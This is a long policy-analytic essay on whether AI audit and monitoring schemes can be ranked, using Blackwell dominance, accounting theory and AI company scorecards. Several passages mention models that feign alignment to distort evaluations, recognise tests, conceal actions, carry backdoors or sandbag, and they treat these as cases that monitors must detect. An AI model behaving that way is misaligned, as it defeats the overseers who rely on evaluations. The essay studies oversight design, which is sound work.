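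Auditors with more access to a model can run every test that auditors with less access can. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues for greater access. It also argues that auditors should see material from outside the model, such as documentation and the developer's own test results.

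By the imitation argument, white-box access dominates black-box access if the auditor runs the same black-box tests in both cases and reports their results separately. But an auditor with only two weeks may spend one examining the model's internals and run only half as many black-box tests. The two audits may then be impossible to rank, even though one auditor had strictly more access.

Auditors can also do worse when they have more information. The AI agent in AuditBench, for example, found fewer flaws overall when it also had the Petri records, although it could have ignored them. Blackwell's theorem still holds, because it compares the best possible use of each source. But the regulator receives the findings of a real auditor, so it needs error rates that reflect how auditors actually use their access.

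Companies have recently begun to offer much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also listed expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. An expert should know, for example, how a model can distort an evaluation by pretending to share its developer's goals.

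Even skilled reviewers with this much material may be unable to interpret it. In METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed overall. METR drew on the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

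Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the underlying science is too immature for much talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that the model learned in training to do well on them. If Cotra is right, deeper access gives auditors more evidence to judge, but a regulator still can't give error rates for their judgements.

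### Do the AI Assurance Levels form a chain?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result.

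Level 1 is the best current practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They think the developers with the most advanced models should soon aim for level 2, which involves more non-public information and a broader look at company-wide risks. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

A regulator would find it convenient if each level dominated the one below, and two of the differences between levels support this. More access dominates less if the auditor keeps running the same tests. Checking a company's statements dominates only reading them if the company would have made the same statements either way, because the auditor can ignore the results of the checks.

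Broader scope is harder to fit into a chain, because an auditor may have to take time away from the model to examine the rest of the company. Suppose a level 1 audit flags 70% of models with a dangerous flaw and a level 2 audit flags 60%, while each raises a false alarm 10% of the time. The level 2 audit also flags 60% of companies with a serious security lapse. The level 1 audit doesn't look for such lapses, so it flags those companies only 10% of the time, its false-alarm rate. Neither audit then dominates the other. A regulator deciding whether to hold back a possibly flawed model would prefer level 1, while one worried about theft of the model would prefer level 2.

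The levels would form a true chain if the standard were cumulative, with each audit repeating all the procedures of the level below, with the same care and on the same version of the model, and reporting those results separately. Separate reporting is necessary because a single verdict on the whole company could hide whether the problem was a dangerous model or a weak password policy. The version matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. A level 2 audit of last month's model may therefore not dominate a level 1 audit of the current one.

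## Why many pairs of schemes cannot be ranked

In the running example, the broad screen flags 90% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, while the deep audit flags 50% and 5%. Neither dominates the other, and statisticians call such a pair incomparable.

### The broad screen against the deep audit

L is the loss from releasing a dangerous model, where holding back a safe one loses 1. These are the expected losses per 1,000 models when the regulator makes the best use of each scheme:

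| | No information | Broad screen | Deep audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5 | 500 | 410 | 295 |
| L = 20 | 900 | 560 | 900 |

When L is 5, the deep audit is better, with a loss of 0.295 per model against 0.41 for the screen. The screen misses only 10 dangerous models, but it leads the regulator to hold back 360 safe ones. When L is 20, the 50 dangerous models that the audit misses would cause a loss of 1,000 units, more than the 900 that the regulator would lose by holding back every model. The regulator therefore holds back every model whatever the audit finds, and loses 0.90 per model, against 0.56 with the screen.

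The same regulator may face both problems. L might be 5 for a model that the developer can withdraw at any time, and 20 for one whose weights anyone will be able to download.

The detection curves show the same conflict. If the regulator accepts false alarms on 5% of safe models, it can catch 50% of dangerous ones with the audit and 11% with the screen. If it accepts 40%, it can catch 68% with the audit and 90% with the screen. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 27%, so neither is at or above the other at every rate, as dominance would require.

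The garbling condition leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a clerk tries to imitate the screen using only the audit's results. The clerk reports a flag with probability a after an audit flag and with probability b after a clean result. To match the screen's rates, the clerk needs

0.5a + 0.5b = 0.9 for dangerous models, and

0.05a + 0.95b = 0.4 for safe ones.

The only solution is a = 1.46 and b = 0.34, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Imitating the audit with the screen's results would require a = 0.59 and b = −0.31, which is also impossible because a probability can't be negative.

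### How common such pairs are

*Anticipatory Reporting Standards* (Christensen and Demski, 2007) remarks that most information sources are incomparable in Blackwell's sense. A rough calculation suggests how common this is for schemes that only flag or clear a model. Each scheme has two flag rates, one for dangerous models and one for safe models. If both rates are drawn at random, and only schemes that flag dangerous models more often than safe ones are kept, a scheme dominates a share of the others equal to the difference between its two rates. That difference is one third on average, so in a random pair each scheme has a one-third chance of dominating the other, and the remaining third of pairs are incomparable. The incomparable share is probably higher among schemes that a government would seriously consider, since officials would drop one that was obviously worse in every respect.

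With three states, two such schemes are almost certain to be incomparable, because the clerk still has only two numbers to choose but now has to match three flag rates. In general, a scheme with fewer signals than states can reproduce another only by coincidence or because someone made one from the other, as when a company redacts a report. A pass-or-fail audit has only two signals, however many failure modes the regulator lists.

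One scheme may be more precise than another and still not dominate it. Renou and Venel cite an example from the statistician Erich Lehmann, which we can picture as two estimates of a model's score on a capability scale. One estimate is off by up to a third of a point in either direction and the other by up to half a point, with every error within the range equally likely. The more precise estimate doesn't dominate, because a clerk couldn't imitate the rough one by shifting it. The clerk could shift the precise estimate by at most a sixth of a point, or some errors would exceed half a point. But however the clerk chose the shifts, errors smaller than a sixth of a point would then occur half the time, while in the rough estimate they occur only a third of the time.

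An estimate off by at most a quarter of a point would dominate the rough one. The clerk could toss a coin to decide whether to add or subtract a quarter of a point, and this would reproduce the rough estimate's errors exactly.

### Few misses or few false alarms

The conflict in the running example often comes from the choice of cut-off. Slater and colleagues used an AI auditor that scores models from 1 to 10. A regulator with a similar auditor might flag every model above 5 or only those above 8. The lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. If each higher score is stronger evidence of danger, any two cut-offs give schemes that cannot be ranked.

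But the score itself dominates both, because anyone who has it can apply either cut-off. An illustrative scheme with three results could contain the whole running example:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| High concern | 50% | 5% |
| Medium concern | 40% | 35% |
| Low concern | 10% | 60% |

If auditors report graded results, a regulator can get the deep audit's error rates by holding back only models of high concern, or the broad screen's by also holding back models of medium concern. It should hold back only the high-concern models when L is 5, and both groups when L is 20. Requiring graded results therefore removes the conflict if both verdicts come from the same evidence. It doesn't help if the schemes involve different work, such as a day of automated questions and a month of expert investigation.

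### Different failure modes

An inspection of a company's computer security and a test of whether its model can help design a weapon look for different problems, so neither can replace the other. The same can be true of two schemes that look for the same problems, if each is better at finding a different one. In the AuditBench experiment, the AI agent was better at finding the animal-protecting flaw with chat alone, and the flaw of agreeing with users when it also had the Petri records. If the two arrangements had equal false-alarm rates, neither would dominate. A scheme that dominates on the full list of states must also dominate on every shorter list, and each arrangement would do worse than the other on a list of only healthy models and models with the flaw it is worse at finding.

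Liu gives two examples in which a regulator cannot establish dominance by checking one failure mode at a time. One is the pair of monitors described earlier. Monitor A separates any two kinds of agent better than monitor B does, but is worth less for deciding whether to let the agent continue (exactly 2/3 against 32/45). Reversing a random third of monitor A's readings reproduces monitor B's results for honest agents and for those that exploit loopholes. But the altered readings are high for 40% of agents that conceal what they are doing, compared with 27% for monitor B.

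Monitor B's advantage doesn't depend on the supervisor's indifference between the two actions with monitor A. If letting an honest agent continue is worth 2.1 instead of 2, the supervisor with monitor A strictly prefers to let every agent continue, and monitor B is still worth about 0.03 more.

In Liu's other example, a monitor tries to name what is wrong with a model. Call the two possible faults a backdoor and sandbagging. When a model has a fault, the monitor recognises it with some probability. Otherwise it issues a random report, which is "healthy" 10% of the time and names each fault 45% of the time. A healthy model always gets a random report. The sharp monitor recognises 40% of backdoors and 80% of sandbaggers, and the weak monitor recognises 39% and 10%, which gives these rates:

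| | Healthy model | Backdoor | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp monitor reports a backdoor | 45% | 67% | 9% |
| Sharp monitor reports sandbagging | 45% | 27% | 89% |
| Weak monitor reports a backdoor | 45% | 66.5% | 40.5% |
| Weak monitor reports sandbagging | 45% | 27.5% | 50.5% |

The weak monitor is worse at recognising both faults, yet the sharp monitor doesn't dominate it. Liu proved that for monitors of this kind, dominance requires more than better recognition of each fault. For each fault, divide the weak monitor's recognition rate by the sharp one's, which gives 0.975 for backdoors and 0.125 for sandbagging. Then a second condition must also hold:

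0.45 × (1 − 0.975) + 0.45 × (1 − 0.125) + 0.975 ≤ 1.

The last term on the left is the larger of the two ratios. The left side comes to 1.38, so the condition fails.

A clerk cannot reproduce the weak monitor's reports by relabelling the sharp monitor's. To match the weak monitor's rates of backdoor reports on faulty models, the clerk could leave 84% of the sharp monitor's backdoor reports unchanged and relabel 37% of its sandbagging reports as backdoors. Healthy models would then get a backdoor report 55% of the time, compared with 45% under the weak monitor. If the clerk also relabelled some "healthy" reports as backdoors and adjusted the other two rates to keep the match, that figure would be even higher.

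The weak monitor must then be better for at least one decision. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and withdrawing a model gains 2 if it has a backdoor, gains 1 if it is sandbagging and loses 3.2 if it is healthy. No report from the sharp monitor justifies withdrawal. With the weak monitor, the regulator can withdraw models reported as having a backdoor and gain about 0.1 per model examined. The weak monitor often mistakes sandbagging for a backdoor, but this regulator would withdraw the model in either case. After a backdoor report, the chance that the model is healthy is 30% with the weak monitor and 37% with the sharp one.

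Both monitors diagnose a fault in 90% of healthy models, so a real regulator would probably reject them. The example still shows that a scheme can be better at diagnosing every fault without being more informative.

### Early reports and late reports

Christensen and Demski use aggressive and conservative revenue recognition as their example of an incomparable pair. If a software company signs a three-year contract, an aggressive accounting rule might let it record the revenue at once, while a conservative rule might make it wait until the customer has paid. The aggressive rule gives investors an earlier but less accurate figure, so which rule is preferable depends on what they need to decide. Christensen and Demski use this point to argue against standard-setters who judge accounting methods by general qualities such as relevance and reliability, a practice Demski had criticised since the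 1970s.

Incident reporting for AI involves the same choice. A company could notify a regulator within days of a suspected incident, when it may still be wrong about the cause, or send a full account after an investigation. Renou and Venel's method for delayed sources can show when the full account dominates. Suppose the regulator makes the same decision twice, and the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A quick notice arrives before the first decision and is right 80% of the time. The investigation reveals the truth after the first decision but before the second.

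The earlier example gave both decisions equal weight. If the second has a share w of the total weight, the investigation counts as revealing the truth with probability w, and someone who guesses the rest of the time is right with probability w + (1 − w)/2. This reaches 80% when w is 0.6. So the investigation dominates if w is at least 0.6, and otherwise the two are incomparable. The quick notice never gives certainty, so it can't dominate as long as the second decision has any weight.

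A regulator that only wants to classify the model correctly does better with the notice, which is right 80% of the time, than with the investigation, which is right 75% of the time on average. The investigation can be more useful to a regulator that may revoke a company's licence. If revoking the licence gains 1 when the model is dangerous and loses 9 when it is safe, a notice that is wrong one time in five can't justify revoking it, but the investigation can.

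This calculation favors late reports because it assumes that the regulator faces the same choice on both dates. Deciding whether to release a model and deciding whether to withdraw it are different problems with different payoffs. Renou and Venel show that when the problems may differ from date to date, one source dominates another only if it has provided at least as much information by every date. A late investigation, however thorough, therefore can't dominate an early notice that contains any information.

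### Whether repetition helps

If one scheme dominates another, many independent runs of the first also dominate the same number of runs of the second. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether repetition can also produce a ranking between two schemes that are incomparable when used once, and later work showed that it can.

*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) discusses an example from the economist Yaron Azrieli. In a version adapted to AI, a decisive audit finds proof of a model's true condition half the time and nothing otherwise, while a steady audit gives the right verdict 90% of the time. When each audit is run once, neither ranks above the other, because the steady audit is better for guessing which of two equally likely conditions the model is in, and the decisive audit is better for a regulator that will act only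 on proof.

Each extra run halves the chance that the decisive audit still has no proof, while the chance that the steady audit's majority verdict is wrong eventually falls more slowly. When both audits are run the same number of times, the decisive audit dominates whenever its chance of finding nothing is at most twice the chance that the majority is wrong. It dominates at six runs, where its chance of finding nothing is 1.6% and twice the chance of a wrong majority is 1.7%. It also dominates at eight runs and at every number from ten onwards, but not at seven or nine.

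Mu and colleagues say that one experiment dominates another in large samples if it dominates for every sufficiently large number of independent repetitions. For two states, they found a test that needs only the tables for a single run. It uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how different a scheme's results are in the two states. For each positive number t other than 1, the divergence is

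Rₜ = 1/(t − 1) × log Σₛ P(s | dangerous)ᵗ × P(s | safe)¹⁻ᵗ,

with the value at t = 1 filled in as a limit. A second family exchanges the two states. If no signal rules out either state, and the two schemes differ in both their highest and their lowest likelihood ratios, one dominates in large samples exactly when all its divergences in both families are higher. As t grows, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the highest likelihood ratio, so the strongest possible evidence always counts.

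The running pair fails this test and remains incomparable at every sample size. A flag's likelihood ratio, dangerous against safe, is 10 for the deep audit and 2.25 for the broad screen, so after n runs the strongest evidence of danger has a ratio of 10ⁿ from the audit and 2.25ⁿ from the screen. A clerk can only mix results, and a mixture's ratio is an average of the ratios that went into it, so the clerk cannot produce the audit's strongest result from the screen's results. For the same reason, the clerk cannot produce the screen's strongest evidence of safety from the audit's results. A clean result has a ratio of 0.17 from the screen and 0.53 from the audit, so n clean screens are stronger evidence of safety than any result from n audits.

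A broad screen and a deep audit can be ranked if one is run enough times. Three independent runs of either scheme dominate a single run of the other, but two do not. Mu and colleagues show that, for any two informative experiments whose likelihood ratios stay within fixed limits, enough independent runs of one dominate a single run of the other. They also show that adding the same independent source to two incomparable schemes can sometimes make them comparable, but only if the Rényi divergences already favour one scheme. They favour neither the broad screen nor the deep audit, so adding a source to both would not help unless that source could settle the question by itself.

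For ordinary decisions, the broad screen and the deep audit become almost equivalent when each is repeated many times. An older ranking by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith, which Mu and colleagues compare with their own, covers only decisions with finitely many options and lets the required number of runs depend on the decision. It ranks schemes by how fast the chance of a mistake shrinks in the long run. Each extra run multiplies that chance by about 0.844 with the broad screen and 0.845 with the deep audit. The screen therefore ranks higher, but a regulator would need hundreds of runs to notice the difference.

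### Repetition with three or more states

Mu and colleagues extended their conditions to more than two states, showed that large-sample dominance requires them, and conjectured that they are also sufficient. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues proved in *Matrix majorization in large samples* (2023) that dominance follows if a wider set of inequalities holds strictly. They didn't know whether any pair could meet the conjecture's conditions without strictly satisfying this wider set.

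Liu's monitors A and B are such a pair. Monitor A satisfies every condition in the conjecture, yet no number of its readings dominates the same number from monitor B. The proof uses the ratio of each reading's probability under each kind of misbehaviour to its probability under honesty. Monitor A's high reading has ratios of 1.6 for exploiting loopholes and 0.4 for concealment, and its low reading has 0.4 and 1.6. For both readings, the two ratios multiply to 0.64. Monitor B's high reading has ratios of 1.2 and 0.53, which also multiply to 0.64.

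A clerk who mixes monitor A's readings averages their ratios, and the average of two different pairs with the same product always has a larger product. To imitate monitor B's high reading, the clerk would therefore need a result from monitor A with ratios of exactly 1.2 and 0.53, but monitor A has no such result. Taking more readings doesn't help. If m of n readings from monitor A are high, matching n high readings from monitor B would require 4²ᵐ = 9ⁿ, which is impossible because the left side is a power of 2 and the right side is a power of 3.

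The result is consistent with the theorem of Farooq and colleagues, because the monitors tie on one of the extra inequalities. For each reading of a monitor, there is a ratio of its probability under honesty to the geometric mean of its probabilities in the other two cases. The inequality compares the monitors' highest ratios, which are both 1.25.

Balsubramani (2026), in *All you need is log*, found another three-state pair that refutes the conjecture. One experiment dominates the other when both are run any even number of times, but never when both are run an odd number of times. For two states, Mu and colleagues had shown that such reversals eventually stop, except when the schemes share an extreme likelihood ratio. With three states they can continue forever, so a regulator that establishes dominance for one number of audits can't assume it still holds with one more audit.

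All these results assume that the runs are independent once the state is known, which is doubtful for repeated audits of the same model. A model that recognises an evaluation once will probably recognise it again. Suppose that the deep audit always finds the same 47% of dangerous flaws and never finds the rest. It then flags models with the other flaws only 5% of the time, as often as it flags safe ones. One audit still flags about 50% of dangerous models. If false alarms are random, further audits can expose them as mistakes, but they can't reveal the flaws that every audit misses. Even a hundred clean results in a row would be about half as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, and no other set of results from these audits would be stronger evidence of safety. A clean result from one broad screen is only 0.17 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so no number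 of these audits would dominate the screen.

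## Why a single score cannot replace the missing ranking

A government with several incomparable schemes might score each one and choose the one with the highest score. This would always produce a complete ranking, because any two scores can be compared. Accounting theorists debated a similar idea in the 1970s, asking whether general standards could identify the best way for companies to report their finances.

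### Demski's theorem

Demski (1973), in *The General Impossibility of Normative Accounting Standards*, proved that no standard can always single out the best accounting method without considering what the users of the accounts want and believe. *A basic theory of financial reporting* (Zhang, 2021) explains that Demski treated each accounting method as a way of dividing the possible states of the world into groups. All the states in a group lead to the same report, so a reader learns only which group the true state is in. Such a method is an experiment without noise. In Demski's model, each user has their own beliefs and decision problem, and the reports are free.

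One method is at least as fine as another if each of its groups lies inside one of the other's groups. For example, a report of sales by country is finer than a report of total sales. The proof uses the lemma that one method is at least as valuable as another to every user exactly when it is at least as fine. This is Blackwell's theorem for methods without noise, where garbling only means merging groups.

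Demski's example has four states and two methods. One method groups the states as {1,3} and {2,4}, and the other groups them as {1,2} and {3,4}. Neither is finer. To apply the example to AI, let the states describe both a model and its developer's computer security:

| State | Model | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Strong |
| 2 | Dangerous | Strong |
| 3 | Safe | Weak |
| 4 | Dangerous | Weak |

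The first method is then a perfect test of the model, and the second is a perfect inspection of security. Suppose the four states are equally likely. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release will always be right if it uses the model test, but will learn nothing relevant from the security inspection. The reverse is true for a regulator deciding whether to order better security.

No score that depends only on the two methods can agree with every user's preferences. If it favours the model test, it is wrong for the second regulator, and if it favours the inspection, it is wrong for the first. If it gives the methods equal scores, it is wrong for both.

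Scoring schemes by how much they reveal doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an inspector checks security first and tests the model only if security is strong. This scheme has three possible results, {1}, {2} and {3,4}, and provides 1.5 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from the model test alone. But a regulator using it to decide on a release would have to guess whenever security was weak, and would be right only 75% of the time overall.

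Demski's theorem applies even when a standard-setter serves a single user. The standard-setter can rank every method if it knows the user's beliefs and payoffs, but it can't tell which method the user should prefer if it doesn't know what the user is deciding. Kenneth Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem concerns a different problem, which is how to combine several people's rankings into one, as when a committee votes on standards.

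### How accountants replied

Chambers objected in 1976 that accounting would have no place in universities if the proof were right, because a discipline needs a body of technique that its members accept as sound. Accountants had no such agreement yet, but chemists had once disagreed about combustion and later settled the matter. But experiments could show which chemists were right, whereas two users who prefer different accounts may agree about all the facts and have different decisions to make.

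Chambers also believed that one form of accounting was better than all others. In his reply to the objection, Demski said that Chambers would choose between two inferior methods by asking which came closer to the best one. Demski proposed starting instead from users' preferences, beliefs and opportunities, without assuming that any method was best for everyone.

Even if Chambers was right that a best method exists, we couldn't use that to rank the others. In the four-state example, a report that identifies the exact state is best for everyone, but whether the model test or the security inspection comes closer to it depends on what the regulator wants to know. Similarly, a government that considers full access to a developer's records ideal still has to choose between two kinds of partial access.

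More recently, Zhang has objected that standard-setters who choose between an asset's original cost and its current market value are deciding what to report rather than how finely to report it. But the list of states can include both the asset's cost and its value. One method then groups the states by cost and the other by value, just as the model test and the security inspection group them by different facts.

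Zhang also suggests, citing Chambers, that all users might agree on which fact is relevant. That would make a ranking possible, because it would limit the decisions that the accounts have to serve. In developing his or her own theory, Zhang limits them by assuming that users are investors comparing the resources a firm has used with the value it has produced. Zhang concludes that balance sheets should report assets at cost, and leaves the needs of creditors to later research.

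In 1977, B. E. Cushing tried to define an optimal accounting principle. According to Bejan, Cushing's definition required every user to do at least as well under that principle as under any alternative, with the principles in all other areas held constant. This is close to dominance, so the definition identifies an optimal principle only where a dominant one exists. In the four-state example, neither method is optimal.

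Public information can affect people who never read it, as when a published audit helps attackers. This is a problem for Cushing's claim, which Bejan also discussed, that an analyst needs to consider only the people who use financial statements.

Standard-setters continued to judge accounting methods by general qualities. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board named relevance and reliability as the two main qualities in 1980, and replaced reliability with "faithful representation" in 2010. Such a list can help a board notice what a proposal would improve or make worse, but the board must still decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

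Ball (2023), in *By What Criteria Do We Evaluate Accounting?*, would judge an accounting regime by its contribution to economic welfare. This is the right kind of criterion under Demski's theorem, because it depends on what people do with the information, but it is very hard to measure. Ball cites a 1993 US rule that made companies report marketable securities at their current value. The rule was practical only because markets had become more liquid and prices easier to obtain, so it is hard to tell how much of any benefit came from the rule itself. The value of an AI audit likewise depends on other institutions, such as a regulator with the power to stop a release.

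### Two scores for the running example

The theorem also applies to noisy schemes. The broad screen and the deep audit show how a common score can mislead. One such score is the area under the detection curve, which is the chance that a scheme gives a randomly chosen dangerous model a more worrying result than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. Another is mutual information, which measures how much a scheme reduces uncertainty on average.

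| | Broad screen | Deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the detection curve | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.072 | 0.095 |
| Expected loss per model, L = 5 | 0.41 | 0.295 |
| Expected loss per model, L = 20 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The screen scores better on area but is the wrong choice for a regulator with an L of 5, and the audit, which scores better on mutual information, is useless to a regulator with an L of 20.

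Each score has an unstated assumption about the decision built into it. For a scheme that only flags or clears models, the area is (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate)/2, so it gives one percentage point of detection the same weight as one percentage point of false alarms. When one model in ten is dangerous, a regulator would weight them equally only if L were 9. The screen is better for that regulator, but the score doesn't show that it may be worse for a regulator with a different L.

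### Scorecards for AI companies

The best-known scorecards in AI policy grade companies, but their designers face the same problem of combining several measures into one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, and scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

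Giving every indicator one point is a choice to weight them equally, so a company earns as much for disclosing the carbon emissions of a training run as for publishing its evaluation of a model's risks before release. Someone studying the environmental effects of AI and someone studying its dangers would be unlikely to choose the same weights.

A modest change of weights is enough to reverse some ranks. Wan and colleagues also publish each company's average across 15 large categories of indicators, which gives the categories equal weight. Data acquisition has 12 indicators and model access has 4, so in this average each model-access indicator counts three times as much as each data-acquisition indicator. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, puts DeepSeek's total at 32, one point above Meta's. The averages reverse their order, as well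 as that of Google and Amazon:

| | Total points | Average of 15 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 41 | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 42% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 37% |

Other ranks are harder to reverse. Google satisfies ten indicators that Amazon doesn't, and Amazon satisfies eight that Google doesn't, so Amazon would move ahead if those eight each had more than 1.25 times the weight of the others. Anthropic has 46 points and OpenAI has 35. Anthropic satisfies 13 indicators that OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI satisfies only two that Anthropic doesn't, on its bug bounty and its policy on deleting data, and would move ahead only if those two each had more than 6.5 times the weight of the others.

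The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgement. Seven reviewers considered evidence on nine companies, organised into 37 indicators and six domains. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their area of expertise and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Four of the companies below the top three received these grades:

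| | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | D- |
| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D- | D- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | D | D |
| Overall score | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Z.ai ranks just above Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade in five domains and a better one in governance. The overall score uses unrounded averages, so Z.ai's lead must come from differences too small to show in the letter grades. Slightly more weight on governance could reverse the order.

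Larger changes to the weights affect the ranking more. With the letter grades converted back into points, Alibaba Cloud overtakes Meta when current harms has more than 3.2 times the weight of each of the other domains. A regulator interested mainly in how companies prepare for future models might instead leave out current harms, which would move xAI from seventh place to fifth. These figures are approximate because the institute publishes only letter grades for the domains.

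The same grade can also result from either poor transparency or poor safety practice. The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it has difficulty telling the two apart. A regulator would demand documents in the first case and better safeguards in the second.

Scores for AI models involve similar choices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which improving privacy reduced fairness and improving safety reduced accuracy, and notes that no framework exists for handling these trade-offs. Anyone who combines such measures into one number has to decide how large a gain in one makes up for a loss in another.

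### Ranking without weights

An analyst can avoid choosing weights by ranking one company above another only if the first does at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. In a Hasse diagram of the result, each company is a point, and a line leads down from it to every company that ranks below it with no other company in between. Two companies are incomparable if no downward path connects them.

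For the letter grades in the AI Safety Index, the lines are:

| Company | Next below it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | Meta, Alibaba Cloud |
| Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai |
| Meta | xAI, DeepSeek |
| Z.ai | DeepSeek |
| xAI | Mistral |
| DeepSeek | Mistral |

Ranking one company above another only when its grades are at least as good in every domain orders 31 of the 36 pairs. For example, Meta and Alibaba Cloud are incomparable because Alibaba Cloud has the better grade for current harms and Meta has better grades in four other domains. Rounding makes the ranking look more complete than it is. The rounded grades place Anthropic above OpenAI, with both at C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads that domain, so the unrounded scores would leave the two companies incomparable.

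The transparency index has many more indicators, and far fewer of its pairs of companies can be ranked. Wan and colleagues publish the share of indicators on which each pair has the same result. These shares and the total scores are enough to work out the ranking. For example, IBM and OpenAI differ on 60 indicators and IBM's total is 60 points higher, so IBM must satisfy all 60.

The same calculation for all 78 pairs of companies ranks only 10 of them. IBM ranks above nine companies, and AI21 Labs ranks above Mistral. Writer, with 72 points, doesn't rank above xAI, with 14, because xAI satisfies two indicators that Writer doesn't.

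A regulator that finds this too strict can limit the weights without choosing exact values. If no indicator may count more than twice as much as any other, 59 of the 78 pairs have the same order whatever the exact weights. The 19 pairs that remain unranked include Google and Amazon, and DeepSeek and Meta. The regulator could also drop indicators that don't matter to its decision before comparing the companies.

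Suppose a government could require every developer to disclose either everything that IBM discloses or everything that OpenAI does, in the same detail. The IBM rule would dominate because it would provide everything the OpenAI rule did, and a reader could ignore the rest. A rule modelled on Google's disclosures and one modelled on Amazon's would each include facts that the other left out, so neither would necessarily dominate.

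### What a score can still do

Under a well-designed score, a scheme scores at least as high as any scheme it dominates. This is true of the area under the detection curve, mutual information, and any points total in which no indicator has a negative weight. It is not true of the detection rate alone, because a scheme that flagged every model would detect 100% of dangerous ones, more than the broad screen's 90%, even though its results would contain no information.

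A regulator can therefore use such a score to show that the lower-scoring scheme doesn't dominate the other. The deep audit can't dominate the broad screen because it has the smaller area, and the screen can't dominate the audit because it has the lower mutual information. Together, the two scores are another way to show that the schemes are incomparable.

Scores can also track one developer over time if the indicators stay the same. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but only 9 of the 100 indicators Wan and colleagues used in 2025 were unchanged. Another 55 were new, and some of the revised ones were stricter. The set of companies also changed, although seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025.

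A company's score also depends on how researchers collect the evidence. Anthropic wrote its own report for the index in 2024, but the index team compiled one from public sources in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't, partly because they revealed facts that weren't already public. Anthropic's five-point fall may be partly due to the change of method.

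Individual disclosures are easier to compare. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. A total score can hide such losses if the company starts disclosing something else.

The AI Safety Index changed less between its two most recent editions. It kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. A change in a company's governance grade is therefore easier to interpret than a change in its current harms grade. Either grade could still change because a new reviewer joined the panel or because reviewers weighed the evidence differently.

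## Ranking more pairs by limiting the decisions or accepting small losses

Blackwell's order cannot rank the broad screen and the deep audit because it requires one scheme to be at least as good as the other in every decision. A regulator can rank more pairs if it relaxes that requirement. This takes an assumption that Blackwell's order doesn't need, so the regulator also needs a way to notice if the assumption is wrong.

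### How the better scheme depends on L

In the running example, holding back a safe model loses 1 and releasing a dangerous one loses L. A regulator's expected loss per model is 0.045 + 0.05L if it follows the deep audit's verdicts and 0.36 + 0.01L if it follows the broad screen's. The two are equal when L is 7.875.

The regulator sometimes does better by ignoring the verdicts. The deep audit flags 45 safe models for every 50 dangerous ones, so holding back flagged models is worthwhile only if L is above 45/50 = 0.9. It clears 855 safe models for every 50 dangerous ones, so releasing cleared models is worthwhile only if L is below 855/50 = 17.1. The same calculation gives limits of 4 and 54 for the broad screen.

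| L | Best use of the deep audit | Best use of the broad screen | Better scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Release every model | Release every model | Neither helps |
| 0.9 to 4 | Follow the verdict | Release every model | Deep audit |
| 4 to 7.875 | Follow the verdict | Follow the verdict | Deep audit |
| 7.875 to 17.1 | Follow the verdict | Follow the verdict | Broad screen |
| 17.1 to 54 | Hold back every model | Follow the verdict | Broad screen |
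| Above 54 | Hold back every model | Hold back every model | Neither helps |

To use this table, a regulator only needs to know whether L is above or below 7.875. The deep audit is at least as good as the broad screen for any L below 7.875, and the broad screen is at least as good for any L above it. A regulator that thinks L could be on either side still can't rank the two.
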